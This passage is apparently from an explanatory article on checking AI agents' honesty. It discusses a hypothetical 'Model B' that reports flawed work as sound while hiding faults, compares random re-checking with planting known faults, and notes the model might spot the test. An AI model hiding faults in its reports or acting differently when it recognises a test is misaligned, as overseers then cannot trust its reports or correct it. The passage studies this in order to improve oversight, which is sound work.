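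She could estimate what Model B hides by redoing some of the tasks it reported as sound, but this is inefficient when faults are rare. If she redid 50 of the 960 at random, she would have about a 58 per cent chance of finding none of the ten hidden faults. She would learn more by planting 50 known faults and counting how many the model disclosed. Model B would hide about ten of the 50 if they resembled real faults and the model didn't recognise them as a test.

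Honest admissions also make checking easier, even if the model doesn't always make them. Barak and colleagues point out that verifying one fault a model has named is easier than searching for every possible fault. If an agent reports that it didn't open the last 20 of the 200 files, the engineer can quickly confirm this from the record and then read those 20 files herself.
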